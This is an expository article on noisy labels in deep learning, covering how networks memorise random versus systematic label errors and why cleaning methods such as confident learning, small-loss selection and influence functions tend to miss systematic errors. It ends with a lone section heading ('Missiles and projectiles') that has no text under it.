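*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, then memorise the exceptions. With random errors, accuracy on clean test data therefore tends to peak partway through training and then fall. Before accuracy falls, the network predicts the true label for some mislabelled examples, according to *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020).

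This order follows from how training adds up the examples' influence. In a simple model with one weight per feature, let the labels be 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". Each photograph pushes the weights of its features up or down by the recorded label minus the predicted probability of "dog".

Before training, the model predicts 0.5 for everything. The 45,000 dogs labelled "dog" each push the weight for dog shape up by 0.5, and the 5,000 labelled "cat" each push it down by 0.5. The net push is 20,000 upwards in both case A, where the errors are random, and case B, where they fall on white dogs. Suppose the model has now learned only that dogs are labelled "dog" 90% of the time. Each dog with a correct label then pushes up by 0.1 and each mislabelled dog pushes down by 0.9, with these totals:

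| Feature | Net push in case A | Net push in case B |
|---|---|---|
| White coat on a dog | 4,500 × 0.1 − 500 × 0.9 = 0 | −5,000 × 0.9 = −4,500 |
| Details unique to one mislabelled photograph | −0.9 | −0.9 |

In case A, the pushes on the white coat cancel out, and the model can fit the wrong labels only by memorising 5,000 photographs individually. In case B, one rule fits all the wrong labels, and the push towards that rule is 5,000 times as strong as the push to memorise any one photograph.

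A real network has to construct a feature like "white coat on a dog" before it can use it, so it will learn subtle features later. It will also be slower to learn systematic errors that affect small groups, because an error on 20 photographs would produce a push of only 18. A network doesn't learn every systematic error at the start of training, but it learns large and obvious ones long before it memorises scattered errors.

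Several other findings support this account. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains that inconsistent examples counteract each other early in training while shared patterns reinforce each other. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) cites a proof that linear models learn clean examples faster than mislabelled ones, and evidence that the two groups pull neural networks in opposing directions at the start of training. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) reports that deep linear models, which are easier to analyse, learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first. A white coat is correlated with wrong labels in case B but not in case A.

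Stopping training early can therefore keep a network from fitting random errors, but by then it may already have learned the systematic ones. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) notes that most methods for selecting clean examples also rely on networks fitting correct labels before incorrect ones.

### Human errors against matched synthetic ones

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, came close to running cases A and B with real labels. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, three workers per image, and made five versions of CIFAR-10N from the results. One version uses the majority vote, three each use a single worker's label for each image, and the "worst" version uses a wrong label wherever any worker gave one. They also made CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes and one worker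 per image.

To check whether the errors depended on the image, they divided each true class of CIFAR-10 into five clusters of similar images. The pattern of errors differed between clusters far more than expected by chance (*p* = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). They then generated synthetic errors with the same transition matrix as the human errors, but placed them at random within each class, and trained the same kind of network on each set of labels.

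| Version | Wrong labels | Test accuracy with human errors | Test accuracy with synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.03% | 87.77% | 92.12% |
| CIFAR-10N, first single-worker set | 17.23% | 85.02% | 91.03% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.21% | 77.69% | 86.69% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.20% | 55.50% | 56.70% |

(The last column adds the gaps that Wei and colleagues report to the accuracies with human errors.)

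With the original labels, the network reached 92.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The human errors in the majority-vote version lowered its accuracy by 5.15 points, while the synthetic errors lowered it by 0.80. Most of the loss from human errors came from their concentration on particular images. In the worst version, this concentration accounts for 9 of the 15 points lost.

Wei and colleagues also counted an image as memorised once the network gave some class a probability above 95%. Networks memorised mislabelled images more easily when people had made the errors. Wei and colleagues attribute this to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images.

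Some of this damage is avoidable. Zhu and colleagues estimated that a wrong label became the most probable one for no more than 4% of inputs in the worst version, much less than the 15 points that ordinary training lost. DivideMix, a method that treats suspect examples as unlabelled, lost only 2.8 points between the original labels and the worst version. Early-learning regularisation, which keeps a network close to its early predictions, did 0.5 to 1.6 points better on the human errors in CIFAR-10N than on the synthetic ones. Many of the human errors therefore seem concentrated enough for a network to memorise easily, but not enough to outnumber the correct labels.

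The gap on CIFAR-100N is much smaller, perhaps because a matrix for 100 classes already describes much of the pattern. For example, the most common human label for pine trees, shrews and streetcars is a wrong one, so synthetic errors with the same matrix mislead the network about those classes too. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) found that label noise reduces accuracy less on harder tasks, but this is a less likely explanation because the network lost 21 points in total on CIFAR-100N, more than on CIFAR-10N at the same noise rate. Some of the "errors" are also questionable. Workers often chose "man" for pictures of a man holding a flatfish, which are officially labeled "flatfish".

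### When real errors do less harm

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) found that real errors often did less harm than synthetic ones. They searched the web for images of the classes in two datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 varied classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models), and human annotators identified the results that didn't match the search term. The researchers then replaced correct training images with these mismatches at ten noise rates from 0% to 80%, and compared the effects with those of uniform random errors at the same rates.

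Web errors did less harm than synthetic errors in three of four settings. Networks trained from scratch on Stanford Cars reached an average peak accuracy of 77.7% with web errors and 53.8% with synthetic ones. In the fourth setting, networks trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on Mini-ImageNet scored 81.6% with web errors and 82.3% with synthetic ones.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the web images did less harm because they resembled the correct ones. Another reason is that most of them didn't belong to any class in the task. If someone adds photographs of white foxes labelled "dog" to a training set of cats and dogs, a network may learn that foxes are dogs, but this won't lower its score on a test with only cats and dogs. Rolnick and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added randomly labelled images to CIFAR-10. Images from a related collection, CIFAR-100,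 reduced accuracy only about half as much as images from CIFAR-10 itself, and images of pure static did not reduce it at all.

These results also differ from those on CIFAR-10N partly because the studies made different comparisons. Wei and colleagues relabelled images that belonged to the task and compared the resulting errors with synthetic ones that had the same transition matrix. Jiang and colleagues brought in new images and compared their label errors with uniform ones.

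Web errors were nonetheless harder to counteract. At a noise rate of 50% on Mini-ImageNet, Jiang and colleagues' training method raised peak accuracy by 16.3% with synthetic errors but only 2.4% with web errors. In *NoisywikiHow* (2023), text models also generalised better with real errors than with uniform ones at the same rate, but many methods that helped with the uniform errors didn't help with the real ones.

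With synthetic errors, accuracy peaked, then fell substantially as the networks memorised the wrong labels. With web errors it fell much less, and hardly at all on Stanford Cars. Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks may not learn patterns before memorising labels when the errors come from the web. But the evidence is ambiguous, because a network could memorise the web images late without losing accuracy on the test classes.

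### Larger networks and wrong test labels

In experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, larger networks were less affected by random label errors. When the training data had 100 random labels for every correct one, the simplest network, a perceptron, recognised only 40% of digits, while the best network recognised 91%. When errors are systematic, extra capacity may instead help a network learn the mistakes.

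Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked whether 34 existing ImageNet models had learned systematic label errors. They used 1,428 mislabelled images from the ImageNet validation set for which most human reviewers agreed on a different label. The models hadn't trained on these images, so they couldn't have memorised the wrong labels. A model that still predicted those labels had probably learned a pattern of errors from the training set.

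| Model | Gave the original, wrong label | Gave the corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.51% | 82.42% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.52% | 73.74% |
| ResNet-152 | 15.27% | 70.45% |
| NASNet-Large | 19.61% | 66.32% |

Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 models on the mislabelled images. NASNet-Large ranked first against the original, wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. There are too few of these images to change the models' ranking on the whole validation set. But when Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled images until the originally mislabelled ones made up 9% of the set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

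The three ResNets in the table share a basic design and come from the same software library, so comparing them with each other gives clearer evidence about size than comparing them with NASNet. Across all 34 models, the relationship with size is weaker. AlexNet and two versions of SqueezeNet, all small or old networks, were the bottom three on corrected labels. But a ResNet-50 from another library gave the corrected label only 66.81% of the time, so the two versions of ResNet-50 differed almost as much as the first one and NASNet-Large.

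The choice of images may also have favoured networks with predictions similar to those of a ResNet-50, because Northcutt and colleagues used that model to find the suspect labels and offered reviewers its top alternative as the correction. They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and saw the same trend, but with only 18 images. They also do not establish the cause. Larger models may have learned errors from the training set, or their developers may have chosen designs and settings that scored well against the wrong validation labels.

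## How do standard cleaning methods decide which labels are wrong?

Standard cleaning methods look for labels that don't fit the rest of the data. Most train a model on the recorded labels and use it to score how well each label fits its input. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) call this a trust score in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*. The rationale is that a robust model learns the pattern in the correct labels differently from the noise in the wrong ones. Users can then remove the lowest-scoring examples, give them less weight in training, or check and relabel them.

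### Confident learning

Confident learning compares each recorded label with a prediction from a model that didn't train on that example, since a network can memorise a wrong label and then repeat it. To get these out-of-sample predictions, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, split the data into four parts, train a model on three and predict the labels of the fourth, repeating this until every example has a prediction. The method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

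The obvious next step would be to flag every example whose most probable class differs from its label. Northcutt and colleagues use this rule as a baseline, but it fails when the model is overconfident about some classes, for instance because they are common. Confident learning therefore sets a separate threshold for each class *j*:

*t*ⱼ = (1/*n*ⱼ) Σ *p̂*ⱼ(*x*), summed over the examples labelled *j*,

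where *n*ⱼ is the number of those examples and *p̂*ⱼ(*x*) is the predicted probability of class *j* for input *x*. The threshold is thus the average probability that the model gives to class *j* when the label is *j*. If the model is overconfident about a class, the threshold for that class rises too.

The method then counts confident disagreements:

1. For each example, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable one. If there are none, leave the example out of the count.
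2. Add the example to a table with a row for each recorded label and a column for each class found in step 1. Northcutt and colleagues call this table the confident joint.
3. Treat the examples off the diagonal, where the label and the class differ, as probable label errors.

The simplest version of the pruning step removes exactly those examples. Other versions use the table only to estimate how many labels are wrong. They scale each row up to the full number of examples with that label, to make up for the examples left out in step 1, and then rank examples to choose which to remove. "Prune by class" removes the estimated number of errors from each labelled class, starting with the examples whose recorded label has the lowest predicted probability. "Prune by noise rate" works on one pair of classes at a time, starting with the examples where the other class's predicted probability exceeds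 the recorded label's by the most.

Removing examples changes the balance between classes, so Northcutt and colleagues give the remaining examples more weight when they train the final model. If cleaning removes a tenth of all examples of dogs, each remaining one gets a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11.

### Case A under confident learning

In case A, where a random tenth of the dogs have the label "cat", the best possible model gives every dog a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". It gives every cat a probability of 1 for "cat".

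All 45,000 examples labelled "dog" are dogs, so the threshold for "dog" is 0.9. The 55,000 examples labelled "cat" are 50,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, so the threshold for "cat" is

(50,000 × 1 + 5,000 × 0.1)/55,000 ≈ 0.918.

A mislabelled dog reaches the threshold for "dog", with 0.9, and falls far short of the one for "cat", with 0.1. The method counts it as a dog with the label "cat". The full table is:

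| Recorded label | Counted as dog | Counted as cat |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 45,000 | 0 |
| Cat | 5,000 | 50,000 |

Confident learning flags all 5,000 wrong labels and no correct ones. The first column also gives the right error rate for dogs, 5,000/50,000 = 10%.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that this works if the errors are class-dependent, the predictions are ideal in the sense just described, and each diagonal entry of the transition matrix is the largest in both its row and its column. They also proved that it still works when the predictions contain errors, as long as those errors don't push a probability across its threshold.

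In Case A, a dog's ideal probability and the threshold for "dog" are both exactly 0.9, so there is no margin for such errors. If real predictions for dogs scattered evenly around 0.9, about half of the mislabelled dogs would fall below the threshold, and the simplest version of the method would miss them. The threshold equals the ideal probability because no cats have the label "dog". If labellers also marked a tenth of the cats as dogs, the threshold would drop to 0.82, and a dog's prediction could be up to 0.08 too low and still reach it.

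These methods depend on the quality of the model's probabilities. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues argue in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) that a network's output probabilities are a poor measure of its uncertainty. They instead use Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats each prediction with random parts of the network switched off, and report that it detects label errors better than ordinary confident learning.

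### Ranking by training loss

An approach that takes less computation uses the training loss, which measures how badly a model fits a label. For classification, the loss is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Networks tend to fit random errors late, so wrong labels should still have high losses after a short warm-up. Small-loss selection then continues training on only the examples with the lowest losses.

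Gui and colleagues proved that this ranking is correct for class-dependent errors if each diagonal entry of the transition matrix is again the largest in its row and column. Under that condition, a network that minimises the expected loss on the noisy data gives every correctly labelled example a lower loss than every mislabelled example with the same recorded label.

The ranking also works with imprecise predictions, as long as the network's probabilities are off by less than half the difference between two entries of the matrix. One entry is the chance that a true member of the class gets its label, and the other is the chance that a member of the mislabelled example's true class gets that label. For the label "cat" in case A, these are 1 and 0.1, so predictions can be off by anything less than 0.45. The threshold of 0.9 in confident learning leaves much less room for error.

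But a ranking doesn't show where to stop. Small-loss methods usually need an estimate of the noise rate, and Gui and colleagues assume in their benchmark tests that it is known. Their method keeps slightly fewer examples than the noise rate suggests. For the 55,000 examples labelled "cat", of which 1 in 11 is wrong, their basic formula keeps 49,000. With a perfect ranking, it would discard all 5,000 dogs and 1,000 correctly labelled cats. (They then adjust the numbers to keep the classes in balance.)

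They also changed the ranking to compare losses only within a recorded class, because some classes are harder and have higher losses throughout. They average each example's loss over training, because the loss at any one moment fluctuates a lot.

Co-teaching trains two networks side by side, each on the examples that have the smallest losses under the other. A network that chooses its own training examples can reinforce its own mistakes, because if it accepts a wrong label early on, it trains on that label and becomes more confident in it. The two networks in co-teaching start from different random weights, so they should make somewhat different mistakes.

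Gui and colleagues replaced half of the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. Of the labels that co-teaching then selected, 92% were correct, compared with 95% for their own method. When they instead changed 40% of the labels in each class to the next class in the list, so that the correct label outnumbered the most common wrong one by much less, the figures were 81% and 85%.

Gui and colleagues also tried keeping the rejected photographs as unlabelled data, as DivideMix does, and letting the network label them. With half the labels randomised, this raised test accuracy from 88% to 93%.

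Down-weighting suspects inside the loss function avoids a separate selection step. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, tested two such functions:

- **Piecewise-zero loss** is the ordinary loss, except that it is zero when *p* is at or below a cut-off, such as 0.04. Examples below the cut-off have no effect on training.
- **Blurry loss** is −*p*^γ ln *p*. With γ = 0.5, its slope reverses when *p* falls below about 0.135, and training then pushes the network away from the recorded label.

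An untrained network gives low probabilities to correct labels too, so Pellegrino and colleagues begin with the ordinary loss and switch once the network has learned something. They use the resulting network only to supply the predictions for confident learning or area under the margin.

### Following an example through training

Area under the margin uses the network's scores from throughout training, not only from the end. At each checkpoint, it subtracts the highest score for any other class from the score for the recorded label. It then averages these margins over all checkpoints. Correct labels tend to have positive averages. If an image of a dog is labelled "cat", training on thousands of correctly labelled dogs keeps raising the network's "dog" score for that image, so the margin for "cat" stays low or negative.

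Averaging the margin over training helps because networks eventually memorise wrong labels. Suppose a mislabelled dog image has a margin of −4 for the first 100 rounds of training and +2 for the last 50, after the network has memorised its label. Its final margin looks normal, but its average margin is −2.

The method can set its cut-off without knowing the noise rate. Before training, it assigns a small share of the examples to a made-up extra class. None of them belongs there, so all these labels are wrong, and their averages show the range to expect from wrong labels with this network and dataset. The cut-off is the 99th percentile of those averages, and the method flags any remaining example whose average falls below it.

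The method works well if the real errors are as hard to learn as the invented ones, which it creates by assigning examples to an extra class. It picks these examples at random, so they share no feature that would help a network predict their label.

### Comparison with nearest neighbours

Neighbour methods check whether similar inputs have the same label. They usually compare the features a network computes just before it assigns a class, because comparing photographs pixel by pixel would mostly match them by background and lighting.

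Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, define the local disagreement ratio of an example as

1 − (number of neighbours with the same recorded label)/*K*,

where *K* is the number of neighbours, set to the square root of the number of examples with that label. An example labelled "cat" in case A would have about 235 neighbours.

They combine this ratio with the distance from an example's features to the centre of the nearest cluster. One variant also includes the size of the network's error on that example during training. A statistical model then divides the examples into two groups, and they remove the group with the higher disagreement or error. As with area under the margin, users don't have to supply a noise rate or a cut-off.

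The neighbours are only as informative as the features used to find them. Fang and colleagues take these features from a network they trained on the same noisy labels, so the comparison depends on the labels more than it appears to.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one example were missing from its training set. Retraining without that example would show the exact change, but doing so for each of 100,000 examples would take 100,000 training runs.

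The estimate uses calculus. Let *g*(*z*) be the gradient of the loss on example *z*, which shows how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect that loss. Let *H* be the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which shows how sharply the total rises when the weights move away from their fitted values. Without *z*, the fitted weights would move by about *H*⁻¹*g*(*z*), and the loss on any example *z′* would change by about

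*g*(*z′*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*).

There are two ways to find label errors with this formula. If *z′* is the same example as *z*, the result is the self-influence of *z*, which measures how much the model's fit to the label of *z* depends on having trained on *z*. A correctly labeled example has low self-influence because the other examples already support its label. If *z′* comes from a set of examples with trusted labels, the formula shows whether the model would do better on that set without *z*.

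The earlier model with a single weight, for dog shape, gives an example. Once it predicts "dog" with probability 0.9 for the dogs of case A, the gradient is −0.1 for a correctly labelled dog and 0.9 for a mislabelled one. Each gradient is that dog's push on the weight with the sign reversed. *H* is 50,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 4,500. Removing a mislabelled dog changes the loss on a trusted dog by −0.1 × 0.9/4,500 = −0.00002, a small improvement. Removing a correctly labelled dog raises that loss by about 0.000002.

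For a large network, *H* has billions or more rows and columns, so practical versions use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely exactly true of neural networks.

### How well do they find artificial errors?

Researchers usually test these methods by changing some labels in a well-known dataset, so that they know which ones are wrong. Fang and colleagues changed between 5% and 40% of the labels in three image collections and then ran cleanlab, the open-source package for confident learning.

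| Dataset | Recall (range over noise rates) | Precision at 5% noise | Precision at 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97–99% | 96% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90–94% | 53% | 72% |
| ImageNet-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 83–86% | 25% | 73% |

Fang and colleagues created all of these errors by picking the given percentage of examples from each class at random and relabeling them evenly across the other classes. The recall figures therefore show only how well cleanlab finds uniform random errors, which are the easiest kind to find.

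Precision was low at 5% noise because correct labels far outnumbered wrong ones. ImageNet-100 has about 130,000 training photographs, so about 6,500 labels were wrong. Cleanlab found about 5,400 of them, but it also flagged about 13% of the correct labels, or nearly 16,000 photographs. At 40% noise it flagged a larger share of the correct labels, about 21%, but its precision was higher because many more labels were wrong.

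Cleanlab could probably have done better, because Fang and colleagues saved computing time by taking its predictions from a lightweight model, while their own method used the full network. Their method had a recall above 97% in all but one of 16 settings on ImageNet-100 (the exception was 68%), but it also discarded many correct labels. When 5% of the labels were wrong, one version removed about a quarter of the dataset. After cleaning, accuracy fell in several settings, mostly those with little noise, and Fang and colleagues suggest that the methods had removed informative hard examples along with the errors.

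Pellegrino and colleagues also flipped labels at random, at rates from 10% to 40%. They report the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. Confident learning with the ordinary loss scored about 0.97 on MNIST, 0.74 to 0.77 on CIFAR-10 and 0.50 to 0.71 on CIFAR-100. At 40% noise, the piecewise-zero loss raised the score from 0.77 to 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.71 to 0.80 on CIFAR-100. The new loss functions had an advantage, because Pellegrino and colleagues tuned them for each dataset and noise rate but ran the competing ones at their recommended settings.

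Area under the margin did better than confident learning on CIFAR-100, with scores from 0.75 at 10% noise to 0.92 at 40%. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because Pellegrino and colleagues used a different network for area under the margin and trained it for 150 rounds instead of ten.

In their original tests on CIFAR-10, Northcutt and colleagues created class-dependent errors by flipping labels according to randomly drawn transition matrices. The simplest version of confident learning found 84% to 91% of the wrong labels at noise rates of 20% and 40%, with a precision of 67% to 78%. Removing the flagged examples raised test accuracy from about 78% to 91% at 20% noise and from about 60% to 87% at 40%. At 70% noise, accuracy rose only from 27% to 32%.

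Comparisons with competing methods are less reliable than these gains. Northcutt and colleagues report 81% accuracy for co-teaching at 20% noise, while Gui and colleagues report about 89% for it on the same dataset after changing 20% of the labels in each class to the next class. The two teams used different error patterns, but they also set up the training differently.

### Hard examples

Many of the correct labels that these methods flag belong to unusual inputs. A blurry photograph of a dog, or a photograph of a rare breed, can have a high loss and a low margin because the training data contains few similar images. Removing every flagged example therefore discards correctly labeled hard examples, which are the most useful for training, along with the mislabeled ones.

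Standard cleaning methods make the most mistakes on rare classes. Chibane and colleagues ran area under the margin on text messages that keyword rules had labelled. About 90% of the messages were legitimate and 10% were spam. The five messages ranked most suspicious were all labelled "spam", and three of those labels were correct. The model was too confident about legitimate messages and not confident enough about spam, so spam labels in general were rated as doubtful.

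The proposed remedy is calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities so that, for example, predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Across 19 datasets, uncalibrated methods removed examples of the rarer classes faster than other examples, while calibrated methods removed both at about the same pace. A few dozen labelled examples were enough for calibration to start helping.

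### The shared assumption

The five approaches calculate different things, but in case A they all separate the same two groups. With ideal predictions, a dog gets these scores:

| Score | Dog labelled "dog" | Dog labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of the recorded label | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Training loss | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Margin (in probabilities) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Share of neighbours with a different label, if all are dogs | 10% | 90% |
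| Self-influence in the one-weight model | 0.000002 | 0.00018 |

Every figure depends on the share of dogs labeled "dog", which is 90% here. The last row also depends on the number of dogs. If the share fell to 50%, the two columns would be identical. Below 50%, they would swap, and the correct labels would look suspicious. Gui and colleagues saw a version of this on CIFAR-10. When they gave 50% or 60% of the images in each class the label of the next class, some wrong labels had lower losses than correct ones.

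All these methods therefore assume that a wrong label stands out against a model, neighbourhood or reference that is mostly right. The theorems for confident learning and small-loss selection state this as a condition on the transition matrix. They also assume that errors are class-dependent, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on the class, so every kind of dog has the same error rates. Jakubik and colleagues leave errors that depend on the input outside the scope of their work. If errors are not random within a class, the reference has to be mostly right for each kind of input separately. A low overall noise rate doesn't guarantee this. In case B, 95% of all labels are correct, but every label on a white dog is wrong.

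## Why do these methods leave systematic errors in place?

A cleaning method compares labels with a reference, which usually comes from the same data. Random errors mostly cancel out in the reference, but systematic errors don't. The reference then contains the same mistake as the labels, so the two agree.

### A model that has learned the error

In case B, where all 5,000 white dogs have the label "cat", the best possible model gives each of them a probability of 1 for "cat", and it is equally certain about the recorded label of every other photograph. The thresholds in confident learning are averages of these probabilities, so both equal 1. A white dog reaches the threshold for "cat" and has a probability of 0 for "dog", so the method counts it as a correctly labelled cat:

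| Recorded label | Counted as dog | Counted as cat |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 45,000 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 55,000 |

Confident learning flags none of the 5,000 wrong labels. The versions that use this table to estimate how many labels to remove get an estimate of zero.

Imprecise predictions make little difference. In case A, a dog's ideal probability was right at the threshold, so a small prediction error could hide a wrong label. In case B, only a huge error could reveal a wrong label, because the model would have to give "dog" a high probability for a kind of animal always labeled "cat" in training.

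The other scores fail in the same way. Suppose a real network gives a probability of 0.99 to the recorded label of both white dogs and other dogs, so the training loss is 0.01 for both. The nearest neighbours of a white dog, about 235 of them, are other white dogs, all labelled "cat", so its local disagreement ratio is 0. Area under the margin includes the short period before the network learns the colour rule, but the rest of training outweighs it. If the margin for "cat" is −4 for the first 5 rounds and +4 for the next 145, the average is about +3.7.

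Confident learning would find these errors more easily with a less accurate model. If a model could detect the shape of a dog but not the colour of its coat, it would give all dogs a probability of 0.9 for "dog", as in case A, and confident learning would flag all 5,000 white dogs. But this model would match only 95% of held-out labels, while one that had learned the colour rule would match all of them. A developer who chose the cleaning model by its held-out accuracy would therefore choose the one that had learned the colour rule, and confident learning would miss the errors.

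Chen and colleagues tested how easily networks fit systematic errors. They trained a network on the correct labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10, averaged its predictions over training, and found the images with the highest probability for some wrong class. They then gave those images the wrong label. At the same noise rate, new networks fitted these errors more easily than uniform random ones, and their accuracy on clean test data peaked lower. On MNIST, test accuracy began to fall very early in training.

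Small-loss selection and area under the margin need a period in which the network has learned the correct labels but not the wrong ones, and systematic errors seem to shorten it. Some of the difference may have another cause, because the systematic errors all went to the most confusable class while the random ones were spread evenly. The period didn't disappear completely. In examples at 20% noise, the network's probability for the true class rose and fell strongly before the network learned the wrong label. Chen and colleagues propose averaging predictions over training to make use of this.

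### Held-out data with the same errors

Out-of-sample predictions guard against memorised labels, but in case B a model can reproduce the wrong labels without memorising them. With four-fold cross-validation, each fold contains about 1,250 white dogs. The model that predicts their labels hasn't trained on those dogs, but it has trained on the other 3,750 or so, all labelled "cat". More folds don't help, because even with one fold per photograph, the model that predicts a white dog's label has trained on the other 4,999.

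The same problem appears in Clothing1M, a real dataset. Chen and colleagues trained a network that disagreed with only 16.05% of the held-out labels, although they estimate that at least 38.17% of the labels are wrong. Even if all the labels it disagreed with were wrong, flagging them would find at most 16.05/38.17, or about 42%, of the errors.

Splitting the data by source can help if the errors come from a known source. If one hospital's scans have systematic label errors, a developer can put all of that hospital's scans in one fold and check their labels with a model trained on the other hospitals' scans. A developer can also use a model trained on a different dataset. Northcutt and colleagues used predictions from a model trained on ImageNet to check WebVision, a collection of over a million web images labeled with the search terms that found them. That model can't have learned errors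 that occur only in WebVision, but it may repeat errors from ImageNet.

### One example among thousands

Influence functions estimate how the model would change if one training example were removed. Removing one white dog from case B leaves 4,999 others with the same wrong label, so the model hardly changes.

The effect is small in the simple model from earlier. Suppose the model has a separate weight for white dogs and gives them a probability of 0.01 for "dog". The gradient for a white dog labelled "cat" is then 0.01, and *H* is 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 49.5. The self-influence is 0.01²/49.5, or about 0.000002. This is about the same as for a correctly labelled dog in case A, whereas a mislabelled dog in that case had a self-influence of 0.00018, about 90 times as high.

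The other dogs in case B have an even lower self-influence, about 0.0000002, because there are nine times as many of them. A ranking by self-influence would therefore put the white dogs first, but only because they are rarer. If the labels were correct and the white animals really were an unusual breed of cat, their self-influence would be exactly the same.

Influence on trusted examples is more useful, provided that some of them are white dogs. The gradient for a white dog with the trusted label "dog" is −0.99. Removing one wrong label would change the loss on that dog by −0.99 × 0.01/49.5 = −0.0002. The loss itself is about 4.6, so this change is tiny, but all 5,000 wrong labels have this effect and no other photograph in the model does, so a ranking would find them. Complaint-based debugging, which starts from outputs that a user knows to be wrong, uses this principle. If the trusted set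 has no white dogs, all 5,000 wrong labels have an influence of zero.

Adding up the individual effects still understates the effect of the group. The sum is 5,000 × 0.0002 = 1, or about a fifth of the loss. But if all 5,000 photographs were missing, the model would have only the shape of a dog to go by, so it would presumably answer "dog", and nearly all of the loss would disappear.

### What selection leaves out

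Even finding every wrong label may not be enough. Chen and colleagues consider an ideal selection rule that keeps all the correctly labelled examples and discards the rest. When errors are class-dependent, whether a dog has the right label has nothing to do with what it looks like, so the remaining dogs are a random sample of all dogs. When errors depend on the input, the remaining dogs can be a different mix:

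| | White dogs | Other dogs | White dogs as a share of all dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 5,000 | 45,000 | 10% |
| Case A after perfect selection | about 4,500 | about 40,500 | 10% |
| Mixed case after perfect selection | 2,250 | 42,750 | 5% |
| Case B after perfect selection | 0 | 45,000 | 0% |

The formal condition is that the correctly labelled examples of each class have the same support as the whole class, meaning that the same set of inputs can occur in both. Case A meets this condition, but case B does not. If the supports differ, training on the selected examples is statistically inconsistent, which means that a learner may not reach the best classifier even with unlimited data.

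The mixed case, in which 55% of white dogs and 5% of other dogs have the wrong label, meets the condition but has the wrong proportions. Giving each remaining white dog a weight of 1/0.45 ≈ 2.2 and each remaining non-white dog a weight of 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 would correct the proportions, but this requires the error rate for each kind of dog, which is normally unknown. Berthon and colleagues call such reweighting intractable when errors depend on the input.

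Perfect selection would still help greatly in case B. A learner might well classify white dogs correctly afterwards, because they have the same shape as other dogs. But it would have no examples confirming that white dogs are dogs, and if many of the cats were white, it might treat a white coat as a sign of a cat.

Real selection rules also discard correct labels. Berthon and colleagues showed this with points in a plane, arranged in three concentric circles, one for each class. They corrupted 40% of the labels on average (the paper's formula implies 50%, so the exact level is unclear), with the fewest errors at the bottom of the plane and the most at the top. They then trained a network with small-loss selection. After ten rounds, the selected points came mostly from the bottom, although the network would have to classify points everywhere in the plane.

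This kind of selection reinforces itself because the network doesn't train on the excluded points, so their losses stay high. Berthon and colleagues show where the selected points lie and rely on earlier research for the claim that such a shift reduces accuracy.

In this demonstration, the noisy region had high losses, whereas the white dogs in case B have low ones. This is probably because each point had two possible wrong labels, so a network couldn't predict which one it would get, while the white dogs all have the same wrong label. Small-loss selection therefore tends to discard regions with inconsistent errors, including the correct labels there, and to keep regions with consistent ones.

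Selection can also exclude rare examples from a region with no errors. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, point out that a large loss can mean either that the label is wrong or that the example belongs to an underrepresented group that selection has passed over so far. In their experiment on handwritten digits, with noisy labels and some digits much rarer than others, correctly labelled examples of the rare digits had large losses, so selection left them out.

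Their method averages each example's loss over several rounds, then lowers that average for rarely selected examples so that they are more likely to be used in training. If their loss falls once the network trains on them, their labels are more likely to be correct.

A trial like this can separate rare correct labels from scattered errors, because scattered errors stay hard to predict. It wouldn't find the white dogs labeled as cats in case B, because their losses fall as easily as those of correct labels. Xia and colleagues also tune the method on a validation set with noisy labels. In case B, a network would score higher on such a set by calling white dogs cats.

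Data cleaning methods treated rare things as errors even before deep learning. Song and colleagues note that earlier methods, such as outlier detection, removed too many correct labels, a problem known as over-cleaning. *Data Cleaning and Machine Learning* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023), a review of 101 papers, describes a similar approach to finding wrong entries in tables, where a value is more suspicious the less often it occurs. Such a check would miss a misspelling that one office had entered ten thousand times, and it might flag a correct but unusual surname.

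### Missiles and projectiles

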